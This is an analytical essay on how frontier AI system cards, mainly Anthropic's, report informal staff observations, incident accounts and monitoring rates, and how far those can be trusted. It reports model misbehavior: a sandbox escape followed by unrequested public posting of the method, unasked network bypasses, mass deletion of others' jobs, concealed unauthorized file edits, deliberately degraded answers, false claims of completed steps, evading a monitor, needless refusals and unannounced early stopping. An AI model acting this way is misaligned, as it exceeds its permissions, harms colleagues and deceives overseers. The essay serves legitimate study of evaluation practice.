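# How Frontier AI System Cards Record and Report Informal Internal Observations

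## System cards and the internal observations they contain

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes how the developer tested the model, how the model behaved and what safety decisions the developer made. Most of the card covers designed tests, such as fixed question sets, simulated scenarios and trials with outside experts. But the developer's employees also use the model in their daily work, often for weeks before its public release, and the card includes some of what they notice. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes many of these observations, and its cards from 2025 and 2026 show in the most detail how an employee's remark becomes a published finding.

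These are long documents. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, puts one recent card at more than 200 pages and describes system cards as covering the "safety, alignment and model welfare properties" of new models. (Alignment concerns whether a model pursues the goals its makers intended. Model welfare concerns whether it has interests of its own that matter morally.)

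### Who writes a card, and which decisions it supports

AI developers write their own system cards, so nearly all of the text comes from employees describing their company's product. Outside testers sometimes contribute a page or two. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Apollo Research each describe their findings in their own words.

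Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is a public account of how the company chose safeguards for each model, released after the decision was made. One internal team tested the models for dangerous abilities and wrote a report, and a second team wrote a critique of it. Both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the official in charge of Anthropic's safety policy. To decide how strict the safeguards had to be, these two considered whether either model had reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or further analysis under the developer's policy. They could not rule this out for Opus 4, so they acted as if it had reached one and put it under a stricter standard than Sonnet 4.

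Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It must still state which thresholds a model has crossed, but it must now also give readers its view of the overall risk. The first card under the new rules was Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The main decision in the card was to keep the model from general release because of its hacking abilities and give it to a limited set of partners for cyber defense. The company notes that its policy did not require this.

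A risk report is a periodic document, separate from the system card, in which a developer argues how large the risk from its models is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, gives the plainest comparison of the two kinds of document. A system card is published with each release and covers that model. A risk report follows its own schedule and covers all the company's models, the threats Anthropic worries about, and its defenses against them. The August 2026 report, for instance, described the situation as of July 15. If a new model is significantly more capable than those in the last risk report, Anthropic must publish an account of what changes, usually in the system card.

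Anthropic reports the results of its monitoring of internal use in the system card but describes the monitoring system in a risk document, so readers need both to understand what a reported rate means.

### Why staff see behavior that tests miss

Developers save versions of a model, called snapshots, during training, and staff often use several of them before release. Test results in Anthropic's system cards come from the final snapshot unless otherwise noted. Staff observations frequently come from earlier snapshots because those were the versions staff had.

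Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often before public release. Pilot use is early use of a model for real work, rather than in a designed test, by staff or a few outside partners. The two overlap, but some internal deployment is not pilot use. For example, the internal traffic that Anthropic monitored for Fable 5.1 included transcripts of evaluations as well as ordinary work.

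Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic saw signs of a large jump in ability. It had let staff start using earlier models as soon as a snapshot looked ready, but it held the first usable version of this one back from its coding tools for 24 hours while a team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick checks. The team found no sign of hidden goals, and the model went into internal use on February 24, 2026. In the six weeks before the card was published, staff saw the model take rare, reckless and sometimes very capable actions in pursuit of a task. This behavior became the card's headline finding, and the 24-hour review had not caught the worst instances of it.

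Anthropic's broadest behavioral test can miss misbehavior partly because the misbehavior is so rare. The test, an automated audit, uses one model to probe another in 2,300 simulated sessions. Anthropic puts the rate at which earlier versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it at under 0.001% of interactions, or fewer than one in 100,000. At that rate, if the scenarios were no more tempting than ordinary work, Anthropic would have to run the whole audit about 43 times to expect a single case. The scenarios are meant to provoke trouble, so the audit is more likely to find a case than this calculation suggests. But they are also short, and the reckless actions tended to occur in long sessions on computers with network access, which the auditing model has trouble simulating convincingly.

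Limited access was another problem, as Anthropic acknowledges. Keeping the model to a small group during the review made it safer to test but reduced the variety of situations it met. A few people working for a day can't easily reproduce the half-broken scripts and missing permissions found across a whole company. A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Using methods that read the model's internal states, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral suite. The company thinks this rate is low enough that its conclusions still hold, but the doubt applies much more to designed tests than to work on somebody's actual bug.

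Tests of ability have become too easy. Mythos Preview beat the top human scores on all of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so those tasks could no longer show limits to the model's abilities. The remaining evidence included reports from internal users, which Anthropic calls "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable."

Daily use also misses some problems. Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic asked employees to spend at least an hour exploring the new models and to report anything surprising. The exercise raised no major new alignment concerns. Anthropic considered this only weak reassurance, and only about ordinary use in AI research, since that is the work its employees do. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic adds that outside evaluators, rather than its own evaluations, caught several recent incidents.

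### Six forms of informal evidence

System cards report informal observations in six forms. The Mythos Preview card contains all six, and the table's examples come from it. Automated monitoring uses a model to read records of internal use and flag concerning behavior. A completion is one model output in response to one request.

| Form | What lies behind it | Example from the Mythos Preview card |
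|---|---|---|
| Summary of casual reports | Unprompted remarks by people using the model, with no fixed form or sampling | "Frequent concerns" about dense, jargon-filled technical writing in earlier versions |
| Incident account | One episode of model behavior | Asked to stop one evaluation job, an earlier version stopped every user's similar jobs |
| Survey result | Staff answers to set questions | 1 of 18 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer |
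| Productivity estimate | Staff members' own sense of how much more they get done | An average of about 4×, compared with having no AI help |
| Overall judgement | One official's reading of conversations with staff and of research work | The model "does not seem close" to substituting for research staff |
| Monitoring rate | Flags from automated monitoring, as a share of outputs | Attempts to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions |

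The categories overlap slightly. Anthropic supports its overall judgement with three episodes in which the model failed at a colleague's task, and these are effectively incident accounts. The Mythos Preview card also has an "Impressions" section, the company's first, with outputs that staff found striking, revealing or funny. This material is closest to casual reports, but it includes some of the model's actual words and not just a summary.

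Survey results, productivity estimates and monitoring rates measure different things, although all are reported as numbers and so look like test scores. A survey result or a productivity estimate measures what people think of a model. A monitoring rate is closer to a measure of what the model did, but it counts the episodes that another model flagged.

### How the section headings changed

The headings in Anthropic's cards give a rough history of the practice. The Opus 4 card of May 2025 describes the hour-long staff exercise in its alignment chapter, under the heading "Company-wide model testing exercise." A section called "Internal model use survey" appears more than sixty pages later among the tests of AI research ability and, like the benchmarks around it, has its own threshold. The card doesn't connect the two sections, although both describe employees trying a model and writing down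 what they think.

By September 2025, Anthropic was already separating what people reported during everyday use from what software flagged. The alignment chapter of the Sonnet 4.5 card has a section called "Reports from internal pilot use," in which Anthropic describes asking for reports of worrying behavior at several points and gathering feedback through informal channels the rest of the time. The section condenses the resulting "hundreds of observations" into two short paragraphs. The next section, "Programmatic monitoring of pilot Claude Code use," covers a system that screened about a tenth of the model's actions in Anthropic's coding tool.

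Anthropic's Mythos Preview card, from April 2026, keeps that separation but puts both parts in one section, "Reports from pilot use," which is divided into "Casual reports related to alignment" and "Automated offline monitoring." "Casual" is an honest label, because readers should not expect the reports to be a sample. Another Anthropic card uses the headings "Informal reports" and "Internal deployment monitoring" for the same two parts.

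The Fable 5.1 card of September 2026 still has a "Reports from pilot use" section. It covers "Internal deployment monitoring" and an incident that an outside partner reported, but has no heading for casual remarks by staff. The chapter on AI research ability has no survey section either. The card still uses staff opinion, but it includes less information about where that opinion came from. When Fable 5.1's twin, Mythos 5.1, scored slightly below Claude Opus 5 on a test built from real internal engineering problems, Anthropic responded that its "qualitative sense" was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for such work.

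### Four questions about representativeness

Reported cases are representative when they resemble, in kind and frequency, the full set they were drawn from. Even a hundred accurate incident accounts can be unrepresentative. To judge whether a published observation is representative, a reader can ask who could have seen the behavior, how many uses there were, how the developer chose the cases, and which model snapshot was involved.

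The people who could notice problems during internal use are employees of an AI company, most of them doing technical work. A model that gives poor advice to a worried parent could therefore go through months of internal use without a complaint. Anthropic points out that problems are also harder to notice in passing with more capable models, because they often do a job in ways the user would not have thought of.

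The denominator is the number of uses, people or outputs from which the reported cases came. Anthropic counted "a few dozen significant incidents" in the internal deployment of Mythos Preview but did not give the total number of sessions. Thirty significant incidents would be alarming in ten thousand sessions, but in ten million they would be very rare. The Opus 4 exercise has the same gap. Anthropic collected over 100 formal issues and about as many informal discussions, but without knowing whether 100 or 1,000 employees took part, a reader cannot tell whether nearly all of them found something or hardly any did.

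How the developer chose the cases matters at least as much. People who are asked to report surprises will leave out uneventful sessions. The three failures that support the overall judgement on Mythos Preview were chosen more selectively. A Claude model helped search internal reports of problems, and people checked the results, looking for cases that were "representative of broader issues while straightforward to share." Those two aims can conflict, since the most typical failure might have occurred in a secret research project and so be difficult to share. Anthropic believes the published cases are broadly representative, and it may be right, but outsiders have only those three cases from which to judge.

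All the severe incidents in the Mythos Preview card involved earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic adjusted its training several times with that behavior in mind. The accounts are therefore good evidence about what such a model can do, but weaker evidence about the version that partners received. It can also be hard to keep track of which model produced which output. On April 8, 2026, the day after publication, Anthropic removed a quotation from the card's section of anecdotes because it came from Claude Opus 4.6, not Mythos Preview.

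## Casual staff reports and the words that summarize them

A casual report usually begins when someone gives the model a job, sees it do something odd or impressive, and mentions it to colleagues in a chat channel. Few of these messages influence a system card. People mention only what they notice and care about, and the developer then selects the reports relevant to its subject. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, Anthropic describes tracking feedback on "alignment and character related topics," which would leave out a complaint that the model is slow. Developers summarize the remaining reports in a paragraph or a short list, with words such as "frequent" and "scattered" where a reader might want numbers.

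### Six weeks of remarks on one page

Anthropic's summary of casual reports on Claude Mythos Preview fits on one page and opens with praise. The model was "broadly popular" among staff, who found that it finished harder tasks than Claude Opus 4.6 and did so more reliably.

The main complaint about the final version was overeager persistence, which Anthropic calls "the clearest theme in internal feedback." The model would keep trying to complete a task after hitting an obstacle, when it should have waited for a person. Anthropic thinks this is a more common and less destructive form of the reckless actions that dominate the card's alignment chapter.

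Staff also sent "scattered positive reports" about how Mythos Preview handled subagents, the extra model instances to which it hands parts of a job. When a subagent reached a wrong conclusion that would have caused trouble with earlier models, Mythos Preview kept following up until it had good reason to trust the result.

Four more complaints concern earlier versions of the model. Anthropic describes concerns about dense, jargon-filled writing as "frequent." The other three, described as "scattered," were needless refusals of research tasks, references to requests or data that did not exist, and "context anxiety." Anthropic uses this last term to mean that the model put too much effort into documenting its work as it neared the end of its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Anthropic adds that "small-scale" use by outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents.

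### What each word commits Anthropic to

Anthropic calls persistence the clearest theme in the feedback on the final version, meaning that no other theme stood out more. But a theme can stand out because many people raised it, because a few described it vividly, or because the people reading the feedback were already looking for it. After weeks of reckless actions by earlier versions, Anthropic had good reason to be looking for persistence.

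Ranking overeagerness as the "clearest theme" also does not show whether the final model was more overeager than the models before it. Suppose 10 of 100 staff complaints about an old model were about overeagerness, as were 8 of 20 complaints about its successor. Overeagerness would go from a minor theme to the clearest one, even though fewer complaints mentioned it. Anthropic's tests are consistent with something like this. In one test, Anthropic altered computer tasks so that the model could not complete them as asked, for instance by telling the model to forward an email that did not exist. The model was supposed to go back to the user instead of writing a new email and forwarding that. Mythos Preview forced a solution less often than Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

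"Frequent" and "scattered" commit Anthropic to even less. A reader can safely conclude only that more complaints arrived about dense writing than about refusals. Anthropic does not specify whether it was counting people, messages or sessions, so one persistent critic could account for many of the "frequent" concerns. "Scattered" suggests that the reports came from unconnected people, but there could have been four of them or forty.

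The most common complaint may also not be about the most serious problem. Readers notice dense writing immediately, but they notice invented input data only if they check the input, and people delegate work partly to avoid checking. The model could have invented data fairly often and still produced only scattered reports, which would understate the more serious problem.

For each of the three scattered complaints, Anthropic adds that the behavior was similar to what it had seen in prior models. This comparison is useful for understanding the kind of behavior, but it doesn't establish whether the rate went up or down. On the page after the casual reports, Anthropic is more specific and gives the word "rare" a ceiling of 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, so a reader knows roughly what the word means.

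### Earlier versions and the final one

Anthropic writes that the four complaints about earlier versions "appear to have largely improved" in the final one. This may be a fair description for staff who saw the problems fade, but fewer days of use also produce fewer complaints, even if the model has not changed. Staff had six weeks in total with all the versions, and the final one was available for only part of that time. Anthropic does not give the number of days or users for the earlier versions or the final one.

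Dense writing is the only one of these complaints that readers can follow through the rest of the card, and the improvement is hard to find there. Nearly 140 pages later, Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's default style as dense and technical, full of shorthand and references to context that the model assumes the reader remembers. The same complaint about notes left in code appears in an account of the model's engineering work, though users could correct the habit by asking. Anthropic quotes "the default keeps snapping back" as the model's own description of the problem.

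These passages may be about different versions. Anthropic does not date the discussions behind the later passages, and some of them could concern versions it had already replaced, so a reader cannot tell whether the partners who received the final version should have expected readable reports from it. The complaint came back with the next generation, and in the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic includes "dense, difficult-to-follow writing in places" among its main themes.

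### The "Impressions" section

The later passages come from "Impressions," a 20-page section that Anthropic added to the Mythos Preview card as an experiment. People usually learn what a model is like by talking to it and sharing what it wrote. Few people outside Anthropic could do that with Mythos Preview because the company was not making it generally available, so the public would rely on the card far more than usual. Anthropic also believes that each model has a character that formal tests capture poorly. It therefore gathered observations and sample outputs from staff in various roles.

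Anthropic tells readers to treat these observations as "illustrative, rather than as evidence which weighs for or against the formal evaluations." They may not reflect "robust or generalizable characteristics," and even a confident claim may depend on who was talking to the model and about what.

The disclaimer is right for much of the section. Staff picked a few short stories and jokes from the company's chat system because they liked them, so these don't show how good the model's stories and jokes are on average. But the section also includes experiments with sample sizes and comparison groups, and readers can give those results more weight than the disclaimer allows. In one, Anthropic asked four models 25 times each whether they endorsed the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Mythos Preview answered yes in its opening sentence all 25 times, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached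 an explicit endorsement in only 16% of its responses. In another, Anthropic let each model talk to a copy of itself in 200 conversations and classified how they ended.

One of the experiments supports a staff impression. Staff noticed that Mythos Preview tended to wind down conversations sooner than they expected, even when it seemed interested in the topic. In 55% of the model's conversations with itself, the two copies ended up discussing, coherently but in circles, their inability to finish. That setting is odd and the result does not exactly match what staff saw, but it is a second source on the model's trouble with endings, and most of the impressions have no second source.

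The part on ordinary chat is less certain. Anthropic reports that internal users compared the model's personal advice to that of a trusted friend. Mythos Preview would respond to an emotional message by acknowledging the feeling and asking what kind of support the person wanted, while Opus 4.6 tended to go straight to numbered advice under bold headings. Anthropic then notes that these observations "echo" the findings of a clinical psychiatrist who assessed the model for another chapter. The comparison is reasonable, but it uses the impressions to support a more formal assessment, despite the disclaimer against reading them that way.

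### A model's summary of what staff wrote about it

For one part of "Impressions," Anthropic gave several instances of Mythos Preview access to discussions of the model on the company's internal Slack channels and asked each to describe its own patterns of behavior, beyond its raw capabilities. Anthropic found their answers consistent and condensed them into five themes: the model works like a collaborator, holds its ground in an argument, writes densely, has a recognizable voice and describes its own habits clearly.

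This passage is Anthropic's summary of generalizations the model made after reading many staff remarks. Its frequency words therefore mean something different from those in the casual reports. When Anthropic calls it "a common report" that the model behaves like a thinking partner, "common" presumably reflects the model's impression of how often the remark appeared. Anthropic does not say how it chose the channels or how many messages the model read.

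Agreement among the instances is weak evidence that the summary is accurate. They were copies of one model describing the same subject, so their consistency shows that the summary is repeatable. If the model tends to overrate vivid remarks, every copy will do so. Anthropic gives a related warning that the model is prone to "overly crisp stories that can overlook nuance," and that the patterns may be less consistent than the text implies. The model similarly wrote that when its confidence is misplaced, it wants a clean answer enough to "round off the rough edges of the data." That habit would distort a summary of hundreds of inconsistent remarks.

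The method does have advantages, since a model can read far more messages than a busy employee can, and employees have favorites and grudges too. The result also includes criticism. One instance described the model as a sharp collaborator "whose mistakes have moved from obvious to subtle," which is a warning to anyone who has to check its work. In a separate test, where models scored transcripts on fixed scales, Anthropic found no sign that Mythos Preview favored itself. But a free-form description leaves more room for bias than a fixed scale does. Anthropic could have tested for this bias by having an employee or an older model summarize the same channels, and by publishing how many messages each thread was based on.

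### Engineering claims under the same disclaimer

The disclaimer is least suited to the part on software engineering, which Anthropic based on internal use and some outside testing. Early testers could "set and forget" the model on tasks lasting many hours, which they could not do before. The model caught subtle bugs that other capable models had missed. When it corrected itself, it changed its approach, while earlier models would acknowledge a mistake and then repeat it. Overall, Anthropic found that users considered the model a large improvement for such work.

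All of these compare the model with other models, and some are claims about ability that a benchmark could test. One rests on a third-party evaluation in which, Anthropic reports, false claims of success and similar lapses occurred at a "significantly lower rate" than with Opus 4.6 on the same tasks. Anthropic does not name the evaluator or give the two rates. Although this result is labeled illustrative, it comes from a designed comparison and is not an anecdote.

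The criticisms are just as specific. Engineers who worked with the model interactively, watching each step, sometimes found it too slow and got less out of it. Its mistakes took longer to find, and several engineers felt that their work was now limited by their ability to verify what the model did. It could be curt with subagents, and it could explain trivial things to them at length while leaving out context they needed.

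Anthropic concludes that the model "cannot be left alone in a production environment" for reliability engineering, the job of keeping live systems running. The model often mistook correlation for causation, and in write-ups of past failures it settled on a single root cause "more often than not." Taken literally, that phrase means in over half of cases, which is a more definite claim than any in the casual reports. It appears in a section that readers are told not to use as evidence, but a partner deciding whether to let the model restart servers would be unwise to disregard it.

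The alignment chapter and "Impressions" describe much the same behavior in different words, and may even draw on some of the same reports. The alignment chapter mentions "scattered positive reports" of the model resisting subagents' mistakes. In "Impressions," Anthropic states that self-correction "is sharper than in earlier Claude models" and gives an example in which the model noticed a subagent's error, worked out the cause and fixed it. Readers of "Impressions" would expect a general property of the model rather than the handful of pleasant surprises suggested by the alignment chapter.

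The engineering passage is best read as weak evidence. The staff who contributed to it knew the earlier models well and used the new one for real work, but they worked for the company that built it. Their criticisms deserve somewhat more weight than their praise, because Anthropic had little to gain from publishing them. The disclaimer's point about context helps reconcile reports that seem to conflict. The model corrected itself well in ordinary coding, but reliability engineers found that it could not change course when the evidence pointed to a different hypothesis. Both can be true, because a failing test quickly reveals a programmer's mistake, while a live outage seldom provides such clear feedback.

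### The same passage in other cards

Several Anthropic cards include a summary of this kind. The Opus 4.6 card, from February 2026, kept the heading used in the Sonnet 4.5 card. By the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had dropped "internal" from the heading and added a line on outside partners. The table compares five of the cards in order of release.

| Card | Whose feedback | What Anthropic published | How Anthropic relates it to other evidence |
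|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Staff | "Hundreds of observations," with no list of themes | Discusses the concerns elsewhere in the card |
| Mythos Preview | Staff, plus one sentence on partners | One complaint about the final version, four about earlier versions, and some praise | Links the main complaint to the reckless actions |
| Opus 4.8 | Staff and outside users together | Five themes, plus two from earlier snapshots | Some feedback conflicts with measurements, but not "importantly" with the overall picture |
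| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Staff and outside users together | Three themes, plus one from earlier versions | Nearly the same wording as for Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | Staff and outside users separately | Five themes from staff and two more from outside users | Some feedback conflicts with measurements, but the overall picture agrees |

For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave a rough count but no themes. It wrote that the observations "surfaced many concerns" covered elsewhere in the card, but did not identify which findings began as a colleague's remark. The later cards include themes but omit the count, so none of the five passages has both, which a reader needs to judge how common a complaint was.

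The basis for choosing themes also changed. Anthropic led with the clearest theme for Mythos Preview, listed the "most potentially-relevant" themes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and listed the "most relevant" ones for Opus 5. Relevance is a sensible criterion in an alignment chapter, because one report of serious deception matters more than fifty about tone. But the most relevant themes may not be the most common complaints, so a theme can disappear from one card to the next even if the behavior hasn't become rarer.

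Even a repeated term may change meaning between cards. In the Mythos Preview card, "context anxiety" means taking too many notes near the end of the context window. In a card two months later, Anthropic used the phrase alongside "laziness" for a group of problems that included abandoning complex tasks for unclear reasons. Someone tracking the phrase would think the same problem had persisted, although the behavior staff were describing had partly changed.

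The sentence "None of this feedback is fully novel with respect to past models" appears word for word in the cards for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Anthropic made the same point about Opus 5. The claim is weak because almost anything with a precedent counts as not "fully" novel. One theme in the feedback on Opus 4.8 was that the model paused unnecessarily during tasks and sometimes told the user to go to bed. Anthropic called the bedtime advice "a strange recurring issue," so it was not novel, but that does not show whether it had become more common.

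In all three of these cards, Anthropic also says that some feedback is inconsistent with quantitative trends, but it does not identify the disagreements, so a reader cannot tell which complaints to discount. A few complaints do match other findings. Staff found Opus 5 condescending, especially in earlier snapshots, and Anthropic's automated audit also detected a slightly more condescending tone. Users of Mythos 5 complained that it stopped early for unclear reasons. Anthropic examined the model's internal states and found cases in which it stopped because of something like fatigue or a limited budget of text, and did not tell the user. Here the casual reports identified a real behavior, and the internal analysis suggested a cause that users could not have seen.

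Separating the two groups of users, as Anthropic did for Opus 5, makes the summary more informative with almost no extra effort. Both groups reported invented data and overconfident claims that the model later retracted. Outside users presumably do different work from Anthropic's staff and have less contact with the company's internal discussions, so their agreement comes closer to independent confirmation than anything else in these passages. Anthropic also had figures on the retractions, but the published passage uses the word "often" and gives no figure. A model that reviewed a draft of the chapter had flagged the summary for understating the internal measurements of retractions.

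For Fable 5.1, whose card has no subsection for casual reports, readers lack even a list of themes to compare with the earlier ones.

### A summary that a reader could weigh

A few numbers would make Anthropic's report of "frequent concerns" about Mythos Preview's writing more informative. The following is a hypothetical alternative in which all the figures are invented.

> About 900 employees used earlier versions over 30 days, and 54 of them complained that the technical writing was too dense to follow. About 600 employees used the final version over 8 days, and 6 made the same complaint. We counted each person once per period and did not survey people who had not commented.

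The number of complaints falls by 89%, from 54 to 6, partly because the final version had less use. If everyone used the model every day, the earlier versions had 27,000 person-days of use (900 × 30) and the final version had 4,800 (600 × 8). On that assumption, complaints fell from 2 to 1.25 per 1,000 person-days, or about 38%, which is a smaller change than "largely improved" suggests.

Even that fall could be due to chance. At the old rate, 4,800 person-days would produce between nine and ten complaints on average, and if complaints arrive independently, there would be six or fewer about one time in six. The comparison is also biased in favor of the final version, because someone who complained in March may not bother to do so again in April. With these figures, Anthropic could fairly write that the problem "may have improved," and readers could see the basis for that wording.

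Such numbers could make informal remarks look like a measurement, so the invented summary ends with a warning that employees who reported nothing were not necessarily satisfied. A company that prefers not to reveal how many employees use a model could publish only the rates. Counting seems feasible, since Anthropic knew it had hundreds of observations for Sonnet 4.5 and over 100 formal issues for Opus 4. Even a much shorter version would help, such as "Eleven people complained, nine of them about versions we have since replaced," which is hardly longer than the original bullet point.

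## Single incidents reported as findings

An incident account describes a single episode instead of summarizing many remarks. A well-documented account proves that a model can do something, but it gives almost no evidence of how often the model does it.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), released on the same day as the Mythos Preview card, describes how the company handles such episodes. Whoever discovers strange behavior reports it on Slack, and staff decide how much effort to put into investigating it. They are less likely to investigate a rare failure with no clear path to serious harm. If they do investigate, they may undo the damage, search for similar actions, change security or training, and possibly publish what they learned. Published incidents are therefore likely to be more serious than typical ones.

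### What a reader needs from an incident account

A reader first needs to know which snapshot of the model acted and in what setting. Developers often retrain a model after an incident, and a simulated user in a test may push a model toward trouble that a colleague would never ask for. The reader needs to know the instruction as much as the action, because deleting a database is a serious failure if the user asked for a backup but not if the user asked for the deletion.

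The account should also cover the harm that resulted, which may be much smaller than the harm that was possible. If a safeguard stopped the action, the episode is partly a success for the developer's defenses. The account should give a cause as well, though the stated cause is usually the developer's interpretation. Readers also need to know how many similar cases exist and how hard the developer looked for them.

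After investigating four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, all built by a single partner, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for others. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Few incident accounts state how many transcripts were searched. Still, four in 481 million is a misleadingly low rate, because most of those transcripts probably offered no opportunity for such an incident.

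### Three incidents from the Mythos Preview card

The best-known incident in the Mythos Preview card happened during a behavioral test. A simulated user gave an earlier version of the model access to a sandbox, a computer environment sealed off from other systems, and told it to try to escape and send a message to the researcher running the evaluation. The model got around the limits on its internet access and sent the message. It then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Anthropic titles this account "Leaking information as part of a requested sandbox escape," which correctly identifies the leak as the misbehavior.

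The table applies the list of elements to this incident and two others. Some entries come from other parts of the card or from the *Alignment Risk Update*.

| Element | Message from a test computer | Internal material posted publicly | Evaluation jobs taken down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | An earlier version | An earlier version | An earlier version |
| Setting | Test with a simulated user | Work for an employee | Work for a researcher on a shared server |
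| Instruction | Escape and message the researcher | Prepare some code-related material | End one evaluation, with warnings to be careful |
| Action | Did both, then published its method | Put the material on a public page | Ended all users' similar evaluations |
| Harm | Exploit details exposed; no sign that the model could reach its own weights or internal systems | Material exposed; contents not given | Lost work that Anthropic calls "costly"; amount not given |
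| Cause, according to Anthropic | An effort to demonstrate success | Recklessness | Recklessness |
| Stopped by a safeguard? | No | No | No |
| Similar cases | Unrequested bypasses in training | Similar sharing found by monitoring | Two mass deletions of jobs, probably including this one |

Anthropic explains in a later passage that the first incident came from the automated audit, not everyday use, and that the auditing model had explicitly asked for the escape. The same passage reports an arguably more worrying result. During training, the model sometimes used the same technique to get around network restrictions without being asked, so that it could download data that made its task easier. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. Readers who dismiss the escape because the model was following orders should also know about these cases, but they appear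 eleven pages later.

The card's main list includes a public posting by an earlier version of the model, but omits how long the material stayed up and whether any outsider saw it. According to the monitoring results, both earlier versions and the final one very occasionally put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open, apparently to show it to employees. These cases showed no malicious intent, and Anthropic added safeguards afterward.

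In the card, Anthropic describes the model as "recklessly" taking down the evaluation jobs. In the *Alignment Risk Update*, Anthropic mentions two incidents in which the model "inadvertently" deleted large numbers of jobs. If one of these is the same event, Anthropic has described it both as ignoring a warning and as an accident. The descriptions may be compatible, since Anthropic does not generally use "reckless" to imply anything about the model's reasoning, but most readers will take the word to mean that the model knew better.

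### What Anthropic observed and what it inferred

Anthropic reports "a few dozen significant incidents" in internal deployment but does not define "significant". The count may not include the sandbox escape, since that happened in a test. Nearly all of the incidents involved earlier versions, so at least one involved the final version. If there were 36 incidents and "nearly all" means 90%, the final version was involved in three or four. The main list includes none of the final version's incidents, although they would be the most useful to a partner about to receive the model.

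The count is also a poor measure of whether the model behaves worse than its predecessor. Anthropic found that even the earlier versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Claude Opus 4.6. It attributes the greater risk to the model's abilities and to staff giving it harder work and more access while checking on it less often. Under those conditions, a better-behaved model could still produce more serious incidents.

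The accounts mix observations of the model's actions and written reasoning with inferences about what it was trying to do. In one case, the model accidentally obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method. It then tried to solve the problem independently. Its written reasoning included a plan to make sure the answer it submitted was not too accurate, which is hard to explain innocently.

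In another case, which requires more interpretation, the model edited files it had no permission to edit and took further steps to keep the changes out of the project's history. Anthropic could see that the entries were missing but had to infer the motive. To support that inference, it examined the model's internal activity during the cover-ups and found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion. It concluded that these versions of the model were aware that their actions were deceptive. The patterns are good supporting evidence, but researchers had to decide what each one represents, and a pattern associated with concealment might also appear when a model is only processing the idea of hiding something.

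Anthropic's broadest inference is that the model was trying to complete its assigned tasks by unwanted means, not pursuing an unrelated hidden goal. The company is "fairly confident" of this, though it says the explanation fits "at least loosely." The training data supports the inference, because whenever the model got around the network restrictions, it used its access only for the task. The inference also fits the circumstances of the incidents, since attempts to bypass restrictions were most common when the model lacked access it needed for a job, or when a bug or an outage stopped its work.

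Task completion is a weaker explanation for the posts on public websites. The model had already escaped and sent the message, so publishing its method did nothing to complete the task. Anthropic's explanation, that the model wanted to demonstrate its success, is plausible, but it requires a broad definition of task completion.

A model with a hidden goal might also be careful enough to cause no incidents at all. Anthropic acknowledges in the *Alignment Risk Update* that a model could in principle decide it cannot risk getting caught. The company has tested its methods by training models to be misaligned and trying to catch them. In the most recent of four such exercises, the alignment audit failed to detect the model, although separate monitoring detected its harmful behavior. In most of the published incidents, the model was probably trying to complete its task. The incidents are weaker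 evidence that it had no other goals, because they include only behavior that somebody noticed.

### Why the 24-hour review missed the worst behavior

The 24-hour review of the first usable version of Mythos Preview included a smaller version of the automated audit and a replay of a week of real prompts from internal coding sessions. Security specialists also tried to get the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the company's most important encryption keys. The model refused even under pressure, and in one test it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it.

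The review found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. The model also sometimes claimed to have performed steps it had not, or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. The team still recommended going ahead, and research leaders reviewed the recommendation before the model went into internal use.

Anthropic later concluded that the review had not tested long working sessions hard enough, and that the most concerning behavior emerged only in monitored internal use. It gave three reasons. As described earlier, the audit struggles with long sessions and rare behavior, and a small group of users gives the model little variety. The team also had only 24 hours, so it concentrated on the most blatant failures.

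More time would let the team look for subtler failures and run enough sessions to catch some of the rarer ones. It would do little about the lack of variety, because each additional user who might expose a new problem is also someone whose systems the model could damage. Some testing inevitably happens during deployment, so good monitoring is especially important then.

Anthropic had already seen the model exploit shortcuts in somewhat similar ways during training. This caused some concern, but Anthropic could not tell whether the behavior would carry over to real work. It still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, with practice runs on earlier snapshots and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

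### An outside discovery in the Fable 5.1 card

The main incident account in the Fable 5.1 card came from a partner outside Anthropic that was evaluating a final and a near-final snapshot of the model. The model ran in a sandbox but could send code to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to retrieve files it should not have been able to read. The partner searched its earlier results and found that Claude Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same evaluation.

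Anthropic rates the incident as low severity because the model did not try to hide what it did, changed nothing outside the evaluation, used no hacking techniques such as faking credentials, and did not appear to be looking for weaknesses. Anthropic adds that the model simply used the extra information to complete its task. The partner called the incident a borderline case and not a severe breach.

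These are reasonable grounds for saying that the incident did little harm, but they are less convincing as evidence about what the model might do elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that the same weakness could, in theory, have let the model run any code outside the sandbox, so the low rating reflects only what the model did with the opportunity. The fourth reason is also an inference about the model's purpose. The partner's opinion is useful because it comes from outside the company, but the partner had built the faulty sandbox and may have had its own reasons to prefer "borderline."

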